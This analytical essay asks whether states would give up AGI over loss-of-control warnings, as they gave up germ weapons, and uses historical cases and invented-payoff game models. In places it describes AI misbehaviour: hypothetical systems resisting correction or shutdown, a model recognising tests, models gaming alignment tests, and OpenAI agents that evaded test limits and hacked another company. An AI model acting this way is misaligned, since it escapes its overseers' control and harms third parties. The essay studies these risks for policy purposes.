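Britain developed biological weapons during the Second World War so that it could retaliate against a German attack, though the Allies overestimated what Germany could do. It gave up offensive work during the 1950s, well before it proposed a treaty. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, write that Britain, France and the United States all abandoned biological weapons because they preferred nuclear ones for deterrence. Their judgement is brief, and cost may also have mattered, but it fits the dates, since Britain tested its first atomic bomb in 1952. The British reached much the same view of the weapons' military usefulness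 as Nixon's advisers, and did so before the American renunciation.

Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War. *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz 2004) describes Iraqi experiments with biological warheads for short-range rockets towards the end of the war with Iran in the 1980s. In 1991 American military intelligence estimated the cost of the whole programme at $100–200 million. Iraq told the United Nations in 1995 that it had wanted the weapons as a deterrent, but UN inspectors found evidence that it had also planned surprise attacks. Koblentz points out that governments have good reason to call such programmes defensive. The American arguments of 1969 gave little reason for restraint to a government like Iraq's, which had no nuclear weapons to rely on and was not thinking only of retaliation.

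South Africa had already ratified the treaty when it started its programme in the early 1980s under a military doctor, Wouter Basson. Cross and Carus place it among several programmes that security services ran against internal enemies. They say South Africa and white-ruled Rhodesia used biological agents against guerrillas, while similar programmes elsewhere concentrated on assassination. A security service has no reason to worry about causing a global epidemic if it only wants to poison one dissident.

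Basson also fits a pattern that Cross and Carus find in several countries, in which an influential scientist promotes a programme while having only a vague idea of its military use. Yuri Ovchinnikov played a similar role in Moscow. Telling a government that a weapon will not meet its generals' needs may do little to discourage it if the generals did not ask for the weapon.

Cross and Carus attribute the end of the Rhodesian, South African and Iraqi programmes largely to regime change. That explanation is reasonable for Rhodesia and South Africa, where white minority rule ended, but it fits Iraq badly, because Saddam Hussein was still in power when UN inspectors destroyed the country's main biological weapons factory in 1996. Military defeat and intrusive inspections better explain the end of Iraq's programme. There is no good evidence that leaders in any of the three countries stopped because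 they had decided the weapons were uncontrollable.

### How many states want biological weapons?

Koblentz used figures the US General Accounting Office published in 2002 to show that the number of states suspected of developing biological weapons had risen from four in 1972 to thirteen. He thought it a mistake to assume that other countries would share the American judgement of 1969, because states that are dissatisfied with their position and willing to use force might see biological weapons as a cheap way to challenge a stronger opponent. He accepted that the weapons' effects are hard to predict, but thought this mattered much less to an attacker who wants to terrorise a population than to a commander on a battlefield.

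Suspicion is an unreliable measure, however. In the essay collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues cite a study of the 44 countries that have come under suspicion since 1915. Only 23 had or probably had a programme, 18 probably never did, and three considered the idea without going further. If the same proportion applied to Koblentz's thirteen suspects, about seven would have had real programmes. This estimate is rough, because some suspicions rest on much better evidence than others.

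Cross and Carus count active offensive programmes instead. Their figures, Koblentz's and the US government's assessment of April 2025 give the following picture.

| Period | Active programmes | States under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Between the world wars | 7 | No count |
| 1972 | No count | 4 |
| Late 1970s | 10, the highest number | No count |
| 2002 | No count | 13 |
| 2025 | 2 (Russia and North Korea) | 4 (also Iran and China) |

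The number of programmes peaked within a decade of Nixon's announcement, so the announcement did not produce a general decline. The number fell later. Bain and Cirincione (2006) reported fewer state programmes than fifteen years earlier, and Cross and Carus think the number is now at an all-time low.

In October 2025 Cross and Carus judged a new biological arms race "highly unlikely". They argue that states have found little military use for biological weapons, and that this explains the small number of programmes better than moral disapproval does. The norms against the weapons have come under strain in recent years, but the number of programmes has not risen, and no country has started one in response to Russia's accusations against the United States and Ukraine.

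The low count is their weakest evidence. They acknowledge that intelligence agencies have often misjudged biological programmes, and that American agencies grossly underestimated the Soviet one. Small programmes are especially hard to find. They also considered AI's effect on the threat unproven, and AI has become much more capable in the year since they wrote. But their case depends mostly on what governments want, and better tools alone would not give a government a reason to use them.

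These cases are a poor sample for judging whether warnings work. Historians know about the Soviet and Iraqi programmes because those governments went ahead, and left behind factories, documents and scientists who talked. A government that considered germ weapons and dropped the idea may have left no evidence. Knowing why the three governments that considered a programme stopped would be more informative than the whole hydrogen bomb debate. The known cases show that a frightening warning can fail, as it did in 1950, and that a country can give up a weapon without one, as Britain did, but not how many governments such warnings have discouraged. Cross and Carus believe that fear of uncontrollable effects has "long dissuaded countries" from pursuing biological weapons, but they do not name any of those countries.

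The ethicists Emma Curran and Nir Eyal, writing in the same collection as Bertherat and colleagues, propose reviving Nixon's argument in a narrower form. They would tell states that germs altered to cause pandemics would spread too easily and uncontrollably to be useful for attack or deterrence. This is more accurate than Nixon's version because it applies only to diseases that pass readily between people. For the same reason, it would not discourage a state from making anthrax weapons or poisons for assassination, which have been much more typical of past programmes. It would also have to convince any government that sees contagion as an advantage, as some Soviet planners did.

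## What are governments told about losing control of AGI?

Governments hear three warnings about losing control of AGI. Some people say that nobody could ever control a system far more capable than its makers. Others say that nobody could control one with present methods, and others say only that such a system might escape control. Since September 2026 many governments have said that humans must stay in charge of AI. None is known to have stopped or slowed AI development in its own country for that reason.

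### Why developers might lose control

The most alarming warning comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They had also helped write *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a shorter introduction for general readers.

Bensinger and colleagues begin by claiming that AI progress will not stop at the human level. They point out that within a year, programs for the board game Go went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. They expect a similar jump in general ability, so that AGI would soon lead to superintelligence.

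They next argue that such a system would pursue goals, because an AI cannot finish a long and difficult project unless it keeps working towards a result despite obstacles. Its developers could not reliably choose those goals. Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting it until its behaviour earns good scores, rather than writing its motives line by line. A system that shares their aims may score no better than one that behaves well only because it expects a test. A system with the wrong goals would also have a reason to stop people from correcting it or switching it off, since either would keep it from achieving its goals. It would probably succeed if it were much more capable than people.

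This argument applies no matter who builds the system. An American superintelligence with the wrong goals would be no more loyal to Washington than to Beijing, so the country that built it first would suffer the same fate as everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this shared threat in terms that could hardly be stronger, writing in their book that "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

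Go is a weak guide to some of this because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can practise against itself millions of times. An AI system cannot practise seizing power from a government in that way. The point about training is better supported. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got round the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the British AI minister from Chi Onwurah, who chairs a parliamentary committee on science, describes the incident. This was far from a permanent loss of control, but OpenAI had not intended its agents to attack another company.

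People outside Yudkowsky's circle also worry about this. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, released a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Almost 65,000 people soon signed, according to the institute, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Unlike Earle Wheeler, who argued for keeping germ weapons as chairman in 1969, Mullen had retired and was not speaking for the armed services.

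Governments get a more cautious account from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the latest in a series commissioned by the countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UN, the OECD, the EU and 29 countries each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but the experts who wrote it had full discretion over its content. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the report treats loss of control as a hypothesised risk in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control is very expensive or impossible.

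### Impossible, unsolved or merely possible

Few people tell governments that control is impossible in principle. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy comes closest, in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024). He relies partly on proofs that no general procedure can predict what every possible computer program will do. Those proofs do not rule out building one program that developers can trust, which is all they need to do.

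Yudkowsky and Soares make a narrower claim than Yampolskiy, though the two claims are often taken to be the same. Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods", but they think governments can still prevent it by acting aggressively enough. The Statement on Superintelligence likewise allows that scientists may one day agree that the work is safe.

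Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, told the prime minister in a letter of 29 November that there were "no known methods" for making sure a model consistently does what its developers intend (AI Security Institute, 2026). The institute's two directors also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. They were less sure what would happen and how much harm would follow. They wrote that capabilities "could" advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, and that they were "highly uncertain" about this. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the letter at length.

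| Claim | What would count against it | Policy that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can ever control superintelligence | One system that stays under control while far exceeding the people in charge of it | A permanent ban |
| Nobody can control it with present methods | A new method that most experts accept | A ban until someone finds one |
| It might escape control | Nothing decisive, though safe experience would lower the estimate | Testing, monitoring and ways to shut systems down |

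Campaigners do not always distinguish between these claims. PauseAI, which wants to halt the most advanced AI work, quoted Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard AI textbook, in an appeal to Britain's technology secretary. Russell had told members of the European Parliament that "eight out of ten top AI researchers" were convinced that AGI would lead to a loss of control. A minister would need to know whether this meant eight particular people or 80 per cent of a much larger group.

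Estimates of the risk are no easier to use. Hinton has said that if he were advising governments, he would put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years at 10 per cent. In April 2024 he said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50 per cent, but he did not limit that figure to 20 years. Bensinger and colleagues quote both figures, neither of which comes from a calculation that an official could check.

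### Researchers who think control is achievable

Other researchers accept much of the argument about training but think the problem has a solution. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith outlined one in a talk at the University of Texas (*Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, 2025). Developers would first get an AI to follow instructions where disobedience could do no great harm and people could judge the results. They would then make sure it was not just pretending. Next, they would study in depth how its behaviour carries over to other kinds of situation, until they had good reason to expect it to follow instructions where disobedience would be dangerous. The instructions themselves would have to rule out seizing power.

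The hard part is moving from safe situations to dangerous ones, because nobody can rehearse a real opportunity for an AI to take over. The earlier steps are also harder if the system recognises a test. According to Faisal, when the AI Security Institute evaluated GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's newest models, the model suspected in 85 per cent of runs that it was being tested. Carlsmith offers a research plan that nobody has yet carried out.

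Many scientists also treat loss of control as a problem to work on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) lists assessing this risk as a research priority, along with evaluating systems and verifying that they work as specified. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss of control "nascent" and says even that is generous. There is no settled way to measure whether an AI would try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on a company's alignment tests may only have learned to do well on the tests.

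A different objection is that people are more likely to give control away than to have it taken from them. McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argues that organisations hand it over one decision at a time, until nobody can refuse. On this view, a company has control only if some named person can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it did, and has something to lose by failing to do so. Although this does not answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who doubt that a superintelligence would let anyone stop it, it applies to the systems that exist now. A company that cannot stop those has little hope of stopping more capable ones.

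Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that governments should plan around superintelligence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but expect its effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the systems can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, the example of Go is misleading, because running a country or outwitting its government is an open-ended task. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient. These measures would be worth taking under any of the three claims,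 but would not satisfy anyone who believes the first or second.

### The case for getting there first

Governments also hear, and often repeat, that AI is a prize. In a speech in April 2026, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, contrasted a country that shapes its own AI future with one "left at its mercy". Her department, DSIT, publicised the speech under a headline saying that Britain "must secure greater control and leverage over AI". By control she meant Britain's power over a technology that other countries might otherwise dominate. Seven months later her prime minister used the same word for people's power over machines. A government can want both kinds of control, but wanting the first is a reason to build more capable AI, and wanting the second may be a reason to build it more slowly.

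The industry is divided too. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The companies asking for a slowdown are among those building the most advanced systems, so their warning is harder to dismiss as ignorance, though an official might reasonably ask why they have not stopped. According to McKee, they answer that none of them can slow down alone.

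### What governments have agreed to

On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses a threshold of capability. The countries that signed at the launch included Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa, but not the United States or China. The signatories promised no limits on work in their own countries, and most have few frontier developers, so they were mainly asking others to accept restraint.

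The Paris Call of 9 November, which President Emmanuel Macron of France promoted, came closer to including the companies that matter. Nine governments and nine companies signed it, according to the text the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs released as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The text lists Britain, France, Japan, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta.

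The signatories named loss of control among the risks they meant to evaluate together. The developers also promised ways to shut down model operations "within their control, including during training and internal use". This is the most concrete commitment in the text, but a company cannot shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded. The promise also assumes that the system could be shut down, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and nobody set a deadline. According to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the agreement was too weak.

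Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, went further. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, he urged governments to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to "evaluate and verify" the risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Guterres does not run an AI programme himself and cannot force a member state to restrain one.

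Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, became more worried during the autumn. When an MP asked him in September about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British testers, he agreed that AI posed national security risks but said it could also help keep people safe, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. On 30 November, the day after the AI Security Institute wrote to him, he called on all countries to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He feared that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human direction, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Faisal reports that, according to Anthropic, AI led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

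Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. It would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, and the latest budget included £500 million for testing advanced models, defending against cyberattacks and protecting public services. His advisers were highly uncertain. He was somewhat firmer, saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point", but he did not order anyone to stop training a model.

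He probably could not have. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on developers' goodwill. In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British policy in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including the lack of statutory access to models, controls on training and a "power to stop". A government without those powers can endorse human control of AI but can do little to enforce it.

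President Donald Trump's statements on AI risk were mixed. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). The same month he brought together executives who signed an agreement that The Brussels Times describes as mainly self-regulation. On 4 October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

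By early November Trump did not "mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (Reuters, 2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (*Trump warns against robust regulations*, Bloomberg, 2026). He had gone from denying the danger to admitting some of it, but he kept his condition about China. Neither the agreement nor the task force required an American company to hold back.

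China endorsed human control earlier than most. In its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023, also a statement of principle, the Chinese government said that developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". James Lewis of CEPA, a think tank in Washington, writes that China has expressed concern about AI as a weapon but seems to believe it can manage the risk without pausing development. He also suspects that it might enter negotiations to slow the Americans down. In past talks on conventional arms, he says, China proposed limits that covered American weapons but not its own. This is an American analyst's reading of Chinese intentions, and Chinese officials could make a similar charge about American export controls on chips.

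The clearest restraint so far has come from companies. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. In this kind of training, developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. Both companies continued to release new models.

### The biological weapons treaty as a model for AI

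The September appeal, the Paris Call and Burnham's announcement do not mention Nixon's decision or the BWC. Guterres told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account, and that AI should meet the same standard. He was asking governments to license and inspect AI as they do those industries. The best-known official link between AI and the treaty is Trump's 2025 proposal to use AI to enforce the ban on germ weapons.

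Campaigners have used the precedent more, though mostly for a narrower purpose. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter from AI researchers against weapons that choose their own targets. The signatories compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported treaties that "successfully prohibited" chemical and biological weapons. They inferred that scientists can help bring about a ban by refusing to let their field be used for weapons. Meselson's part in the American decision gives that some support, and in 2019 the institute gave him an award for his work on the BWC. But the phrase "successfully prohibited" overlooks the Soviet biological weapons programme, which grew after the treaty. The letter was also about one type of weapon, which a government can give up while continuing to use AI for other purposes.

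Lewis draws nearly the opposite lesson. He wrote after American researchers had used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria, which prompted calls for new agreements. He would rather add to the BWC than negotiate a treaty on AI, because "AI is not a weapon", though it can improve existing weapons and perhaps create new ones. He thinks an AI treaty would need a shared sense of threat, which the superpowers had after the Cuban missile crisis but which does not yet exist for AI. He thinks it would also need agreed thresholds, and that nobody knows enough to write them.

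Lewis also repeats the old claim that biological weapons cannot be controlled, writing that they are "just as likely to turn around and infect the attacker". This overstates the danger of most agents in the American stockpile, which rarely spread from person to person. He uses the claim to explain why states would hesitate to use such weapons even if AI made them easier to design, and does not apply it to AI itself. Yudkowsky and Soares do say that superintelligence would turn on whoever built it, but they are asking governments to act on a danger that no government has yet seen.

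## Would governments give up AGI for the reasons they gave up germ weapons?

Governments are unlikely to give up AGI for the reasons Nixon gave up germ weapons, because his reasons depended on the United States having little to lose. A government would expect AGI to be very valuable. It would have good reason to hold back if the danger outweighed that value and it expected its rivals to hold back too. But each government would act on its own estimate of the danger, and those estimates could differ, just as Soviet leaders judged germ weapons very differently from Nixon's advisers.

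### What a government would be giving up

In October 1969 National Security Council staff wrote that they knew of no country that considered biological warfare "a vital or even an important link to its national security". They saw no military advantage that would outweigh the political damage from keeping a full capability. By contrast, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) write in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that the first country to develop AGI might gain new markets, influence over technical standards and a military advantage.

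In 1969, one reason for thinking biological weapons were of little use was that they were "uncontrollable" and could drift off the target. People who call AGI uncontrollable mean that it would be too capable for people to restrain, but the same capability would make it immensely useful to anyone who did restrain it. An official who accepts their warning about AGI's power but doubts that it would be uncontrollable can therefore end up wanting it more.

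| Condition | Germ weapons, 1969 | AGI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Added value | Little for a nuclear power | Possibly enormous |
| Substitutes | Nuclear weapons | Existing and specialised AI, in part |
| Domestic defenders | The Joint Chiefs, who gave way | Companies, investors and some officials |
| Evidence of danger | Two decades of field trials | Incidents with weaker systems |
| Ease of cheating | Easy | Hard at the largest sites, easy in small-scale research |
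| Civilian uses | None for the weapons; much of the research overlapped with medicine | Most current uses of AI |

The American germ programme cost $36.4 million a year, or very roughly $330 million in today's money. Anthropic alone had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), so it takes in the equivalent of the programme's annual cost about every two days. It has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, had revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, according to Xinhua.

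These figures compare a government expense with companies' income, and that difference is important. Washington saved money by closing the germ programme, but stopping AGI would threaten some of the country's largest companies and their lenders. The companies could still sell their existing models, but they made their spending commitments on the assumption that demand for computing would keep growing.

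Nixon could also rely on nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) suggests that several specialised systems, each better than people at one kind of work, might partly substitute for AGI by bringing similar economic benefits. It also points out that superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage only if it could defeat other countries' nuclear deterrents. Generals who expected their nuclear missiles to remain a credible threat would have less reason to fear a rival's superintelligence, much as Nixon's advisers had less reason to fear Soviet anthrax.

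No industry sold germ weapons or lobbied for them in 1969. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that technology lobbyists turned Congress away from AI regulation by arguing that strict safety rules would give America's lead to China. But some leading developers now want a slowdown, and they might come to act like Melvin Laird, who was willing to give up germ weapons to protect nerve gas. If public fear of superintelligence began to threaten ordinary AI products, a company might support a ban on superintelligence to protect those products. No company has yet shown signs of reasoning this way.

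The evidence of danger is weaker too, at least in one respect. American officials could draw on field trials of germ weapons, but nobody has built a superintelligence to test, and a failed test might be impossible to reverse. Governments have to reason from incidents with weaker systems, such as the OpenAI agents that hacked another company in July. They can also see every day that those systems are useful.

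Civilian uses make any agreement harder to write. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found two obstacles to controlling a technology. Its military uses may look like its civilian ones, so inspectors have to look closely, and it may be used throughout a country's economy and armed forces, so close inspection will reveal secrets. AI in general presents both obstacles, while germ weapons presented mainly the first. A weapons laboratory could pass for a vaccine laboratory, but no army or industry depended on anthrax bombs.

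Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would present neither difficulty, because it would need the very largest data centres and because nothing can depend on a system that does not yet exist. This argument is only half convincing, because companies train their largest models to sell them, and any of those models might also be a step towards superintelligence. A government would have to forbid a company's next product while allowing the previous one.

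### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose two states must each decide whether to build AGI. If either builds it, control fails with probability *q*, in which case both states lose 100, even if one abstained. If control holds, the winner gains 10 and the loser loses 10. If both build it, each is equally likely to win, and *q* stays the same. If neither builds it, both get 0. All these numbers are invented.

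If *q* = 0.2, a state that builds alone has a 0.8 chance of gaining 10 and a 0.2 chance of losing 100, which averages −12. A state that abstains while its rival builds has a 0.8 chance of losing 10 and a 0.2 chance of losing 100, which averages −28. If both build, each is as likely to win as to lose, so the 10s cancel out and leave a 0.2 chance of losing 100, which averages −20.

| Average result for this state, *q* = 0.2 | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
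|---|---|---|
| This state abstains | 0 | −28 |
| This state builds | −12 | −20 |

The state does best by copying its rival. Building lowers its payoff by 12 if the rival abstains and raises it by 8 if the rival builds, so the state will build if it thinks the rival is more than 60 per cent likely to do so.

For any *q*, building alone yields 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, or 10 − 110*q*, which is positive only when *q* is below 1/11, about 9 per cent. If the rival builds, a state does 10(1 − *q*) better by building too than by abstaining, so building is the better choice whenever *q* is below 1.

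| *q* | Result of building alone | When this state builds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +4.5 | Always |
| 0.1 | −1 | If the rival is more than 10% likely to build |
| 0.2 | −12 | If the rival is more than 60% likely to build |
| 0.5 | −45 | If the rival is more than 90% likely to build |
| 1 | −100 | Never |

If the chance of disaster is below 1/11, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each builds AGI regardless of what the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. Above 1/11 their problem is trust, because each would abstain if it could be sure the other would too. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses nearly the same model and reaches the same threshold for a disaster ten times as bad as winning is good. If the disaster were 99 times as bad, the threshold would fall to 1 per cent. Abraham and colleagues find a similar dividing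 line by comparing the shared harm from haste with the extra gain a country can expect from hurrying while its rival does not.

If the 10s are zero instead, nobody gains by winning or suffers by losing. Building alone yields −100*q*, and building when a rival also builds changes nothing, so building never leaves a country better off. This resembles the American view of germ weapons in 1969. When there is very little to gain, even a small danger is enough reason to stop, so officials don't need to agree on how large the danger is. But if AGI is worth a great deal, the size of *q* matters very much.

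Racing would probably raise *q*, since hurried developers skip precautions. Suppose control fails with probability 0.2 if one state builds and 0.25 if both do. If its rival builds, a state now gets −25 from building, instead of −20, and −28 from abstaining. It therefore builds only if it thinks its rival is more than 80 per cent likely to build. If racing raises the probability of failure above 0.28, abstaining is better whatever the rival does. That would happen if each state's system had an independent 0.2 chance of escaping control, because the chance of at least one escaping would be 0.36.

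However, a more dangerous race does not always encourage restraint. If control fails with probability 0.05 for a lone builder and 0.15 in a race, building alone yields +4.5, while joining a race yields −15, slightly worse than the −14.5 from standing aside. Each state then wants to be the only builder, so it has a reason to start early and convince its rival that it will not stop.

Players may also respond to danger less calmly than this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players took more risks when they fell behind. In the game, the unsafe choice gave a higher return in every round, but the risk of disaster accumulated. Two players who always chose safety could each expect 59, while two who never did could each expect 68 before allowing for the chance of disaster. Both were therefore better off always choosing safety if that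 chance exceeded about 13 per cent.

The illustration leaves out what states earn before AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues include this in a longer version of their model, where each country profits from ordinary progress until then. Restraint is easier to sustain if careful development earns more than fast development in the meantime. For AI companies it probably does not, because customers tend to move to the best model available. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND study, finds that adding risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

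It also assumes equal racers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also covers races in which one state leads. The paper assumes a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if the winner paused for safety. If the racers are equal, the winner takes everything and there is little doubt about the technology, the paper's formulas imply that both states race when they consider a catastrophe less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, and both pause when they consider it more than about 8.9 times as bad. In between, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. When one state is well ahead, there is also a range in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

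That last case looks rather like 1971, when the United States had stopped and the Soviet Union, far behind in biology, was expanding. But pausing in Roussel and colleagues' model is more attractive than Nixon's kind of renunciation, because a state that pauses can still win, and wins safely. A state asked to give up AGI for good would have no chance of winning.

### Would a cheater gain anything?

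People who think AGI is truly uncontrollable have a good answer to the fear that states would cheat on a treaty. If *q* is 1, a state that secretly builds AGI loses 100 along with everyone else, and if its rival is already building, it loses 100 whatever it does. A state never gains by cheating, so restraint is in its own interest and a treaty hardly needs enforcing. By contrast, a cheater can keep an ordinary weapon and use it against states that gave theirs up.

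Katzke and Futerman argue that restraint could be self-enforcing even if disaster were not certain. They reason that if superintelligence could overpower a great power's armed forces, as those who want to race assume, it could also overpower the state that built it. Even a controlled system would give a few people within that state enormous power, and rivals might go to war to stop the project before it was finished. A rational state would therefore cheat only if it thought another state was cheating, so checks on compliance need not be perfect.

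The illustration supports them up to a point. At *q* = 0.2 a state can tolerate up to a 60 per cent chance that its rival is cheating, so inspections that left a 30 per cent chance would be good enough. They would not be at *q* = 0.1, where the limit is 10 per cent. If the danger is barely large enough to make restraint worthwhile, the checks have to be very good.

Biopreparat shows that this argument works only if the rival believes it. Soviet leaders did not share the American view that a cheater would gain little from germ weapons. A state deciding whether to build AGI will likewise use its own estimate of *q*, whatever the true figure is.

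Suppose Washington puts *q* at 0.9 and Beijing puts it at 0.05. Beijing expects to gain by building, whatever Washington does. Washington expects −90 if it joins the race and −91 if it stands aside, so it would gain almost nothing from racing and could not save itself by abstaining. It would do much better to change Beijing's mind or stop the Chinese project. Katzke and Futerman describe how a frightened state might try to stop a rival's project with cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centres and chip factories. Washington's belief, which was supposed to make enforcement unnecessary, could then lead to war.

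Soviet planners could hope to keep an epidemic far from home and vaccinate their own people. If the warnings about superintelligence are right, its builder would have no such protection and would probably be among the first to suffer. A government that understood this would have a stronger reason to give up AGI than Moscow had to give up germ weapons.

But the Soviet government continued its germ weapons programme after anthrax from one of its institutes killed dozens of its citizens. The officers and scientists who ran the programme gained money and rank for as long as it lasted. A company or a ministry could likewise profit for years from an AGI project that was bad for its country. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out rivalries within states.

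A state can also believe the warning and race anyway. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that, if it holds back, China will build one and either lose control of it or have the United States at its mercy. A government that cares above all about its own survival would accept the 10 per cent risk. Katzke and Futerman's remedy is for both sides to abstain, which again raises the problem of trust.

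Roussel and colleagues think governments' fear of losing control is growing, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the new institutes that test AI. Their evidence is mixed, since it includes President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which made developers share safety test results with the government but which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Governments have expressed more concern since then, but a state can sign a statement about human control without raising its estimate of *q* enough to abstain.

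Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an example of how recognising a grave shared risk can lead adversaries to show restraint. It is a poor example, because the Soviet Union expanded its programme. They are more convincing when they argue that a country will want to speed up if it expects its rival to, so cooperation depends on each being able to check what the other is doing.

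### Could the warning make AGI more attractive?

A warning about AGI may raise a government's estimate of the value of winning as well as the danger. Suppose officials start with *q* at 0.2 and the value of winning at 10, so that building alone yields −12. Campaigners then persuade them that AGI is both more dangerous and far more powerful than they thought. They now put *q* at 0.3, and the gain from winning and the loss from coming second at 50 each. Building alone yields 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100, or +5. The officials now want to build AGI rather than abstain, even though they fear it more than they did before.

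Something like this happened with the hydrogen bomb, and al-Zawahiri's memo records a similar reaction to American talk about germ weapons. But the danger varies with the warning. Campaigners who say that no one would win a race to superintelligence are trying to lower the perceived value of the prize towards zero, where the United States put the value of germ weapons. In the illustration, convincing a government that victory is worthless would help them more than raising its estimate of *q* from 0.2 to 0.3. This is hard because companies are telling the same government how much AI could do for it.

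The warning could also direct money and talent to the problem of control, a natural response to the claim that nobody can control superintelligence *with present methods*. Yuri Ovchinnikov used the weaknesses of older germ weapons to argue for more research, and a laboratory that says control is unsolved can similarly ask for funds to solve it.

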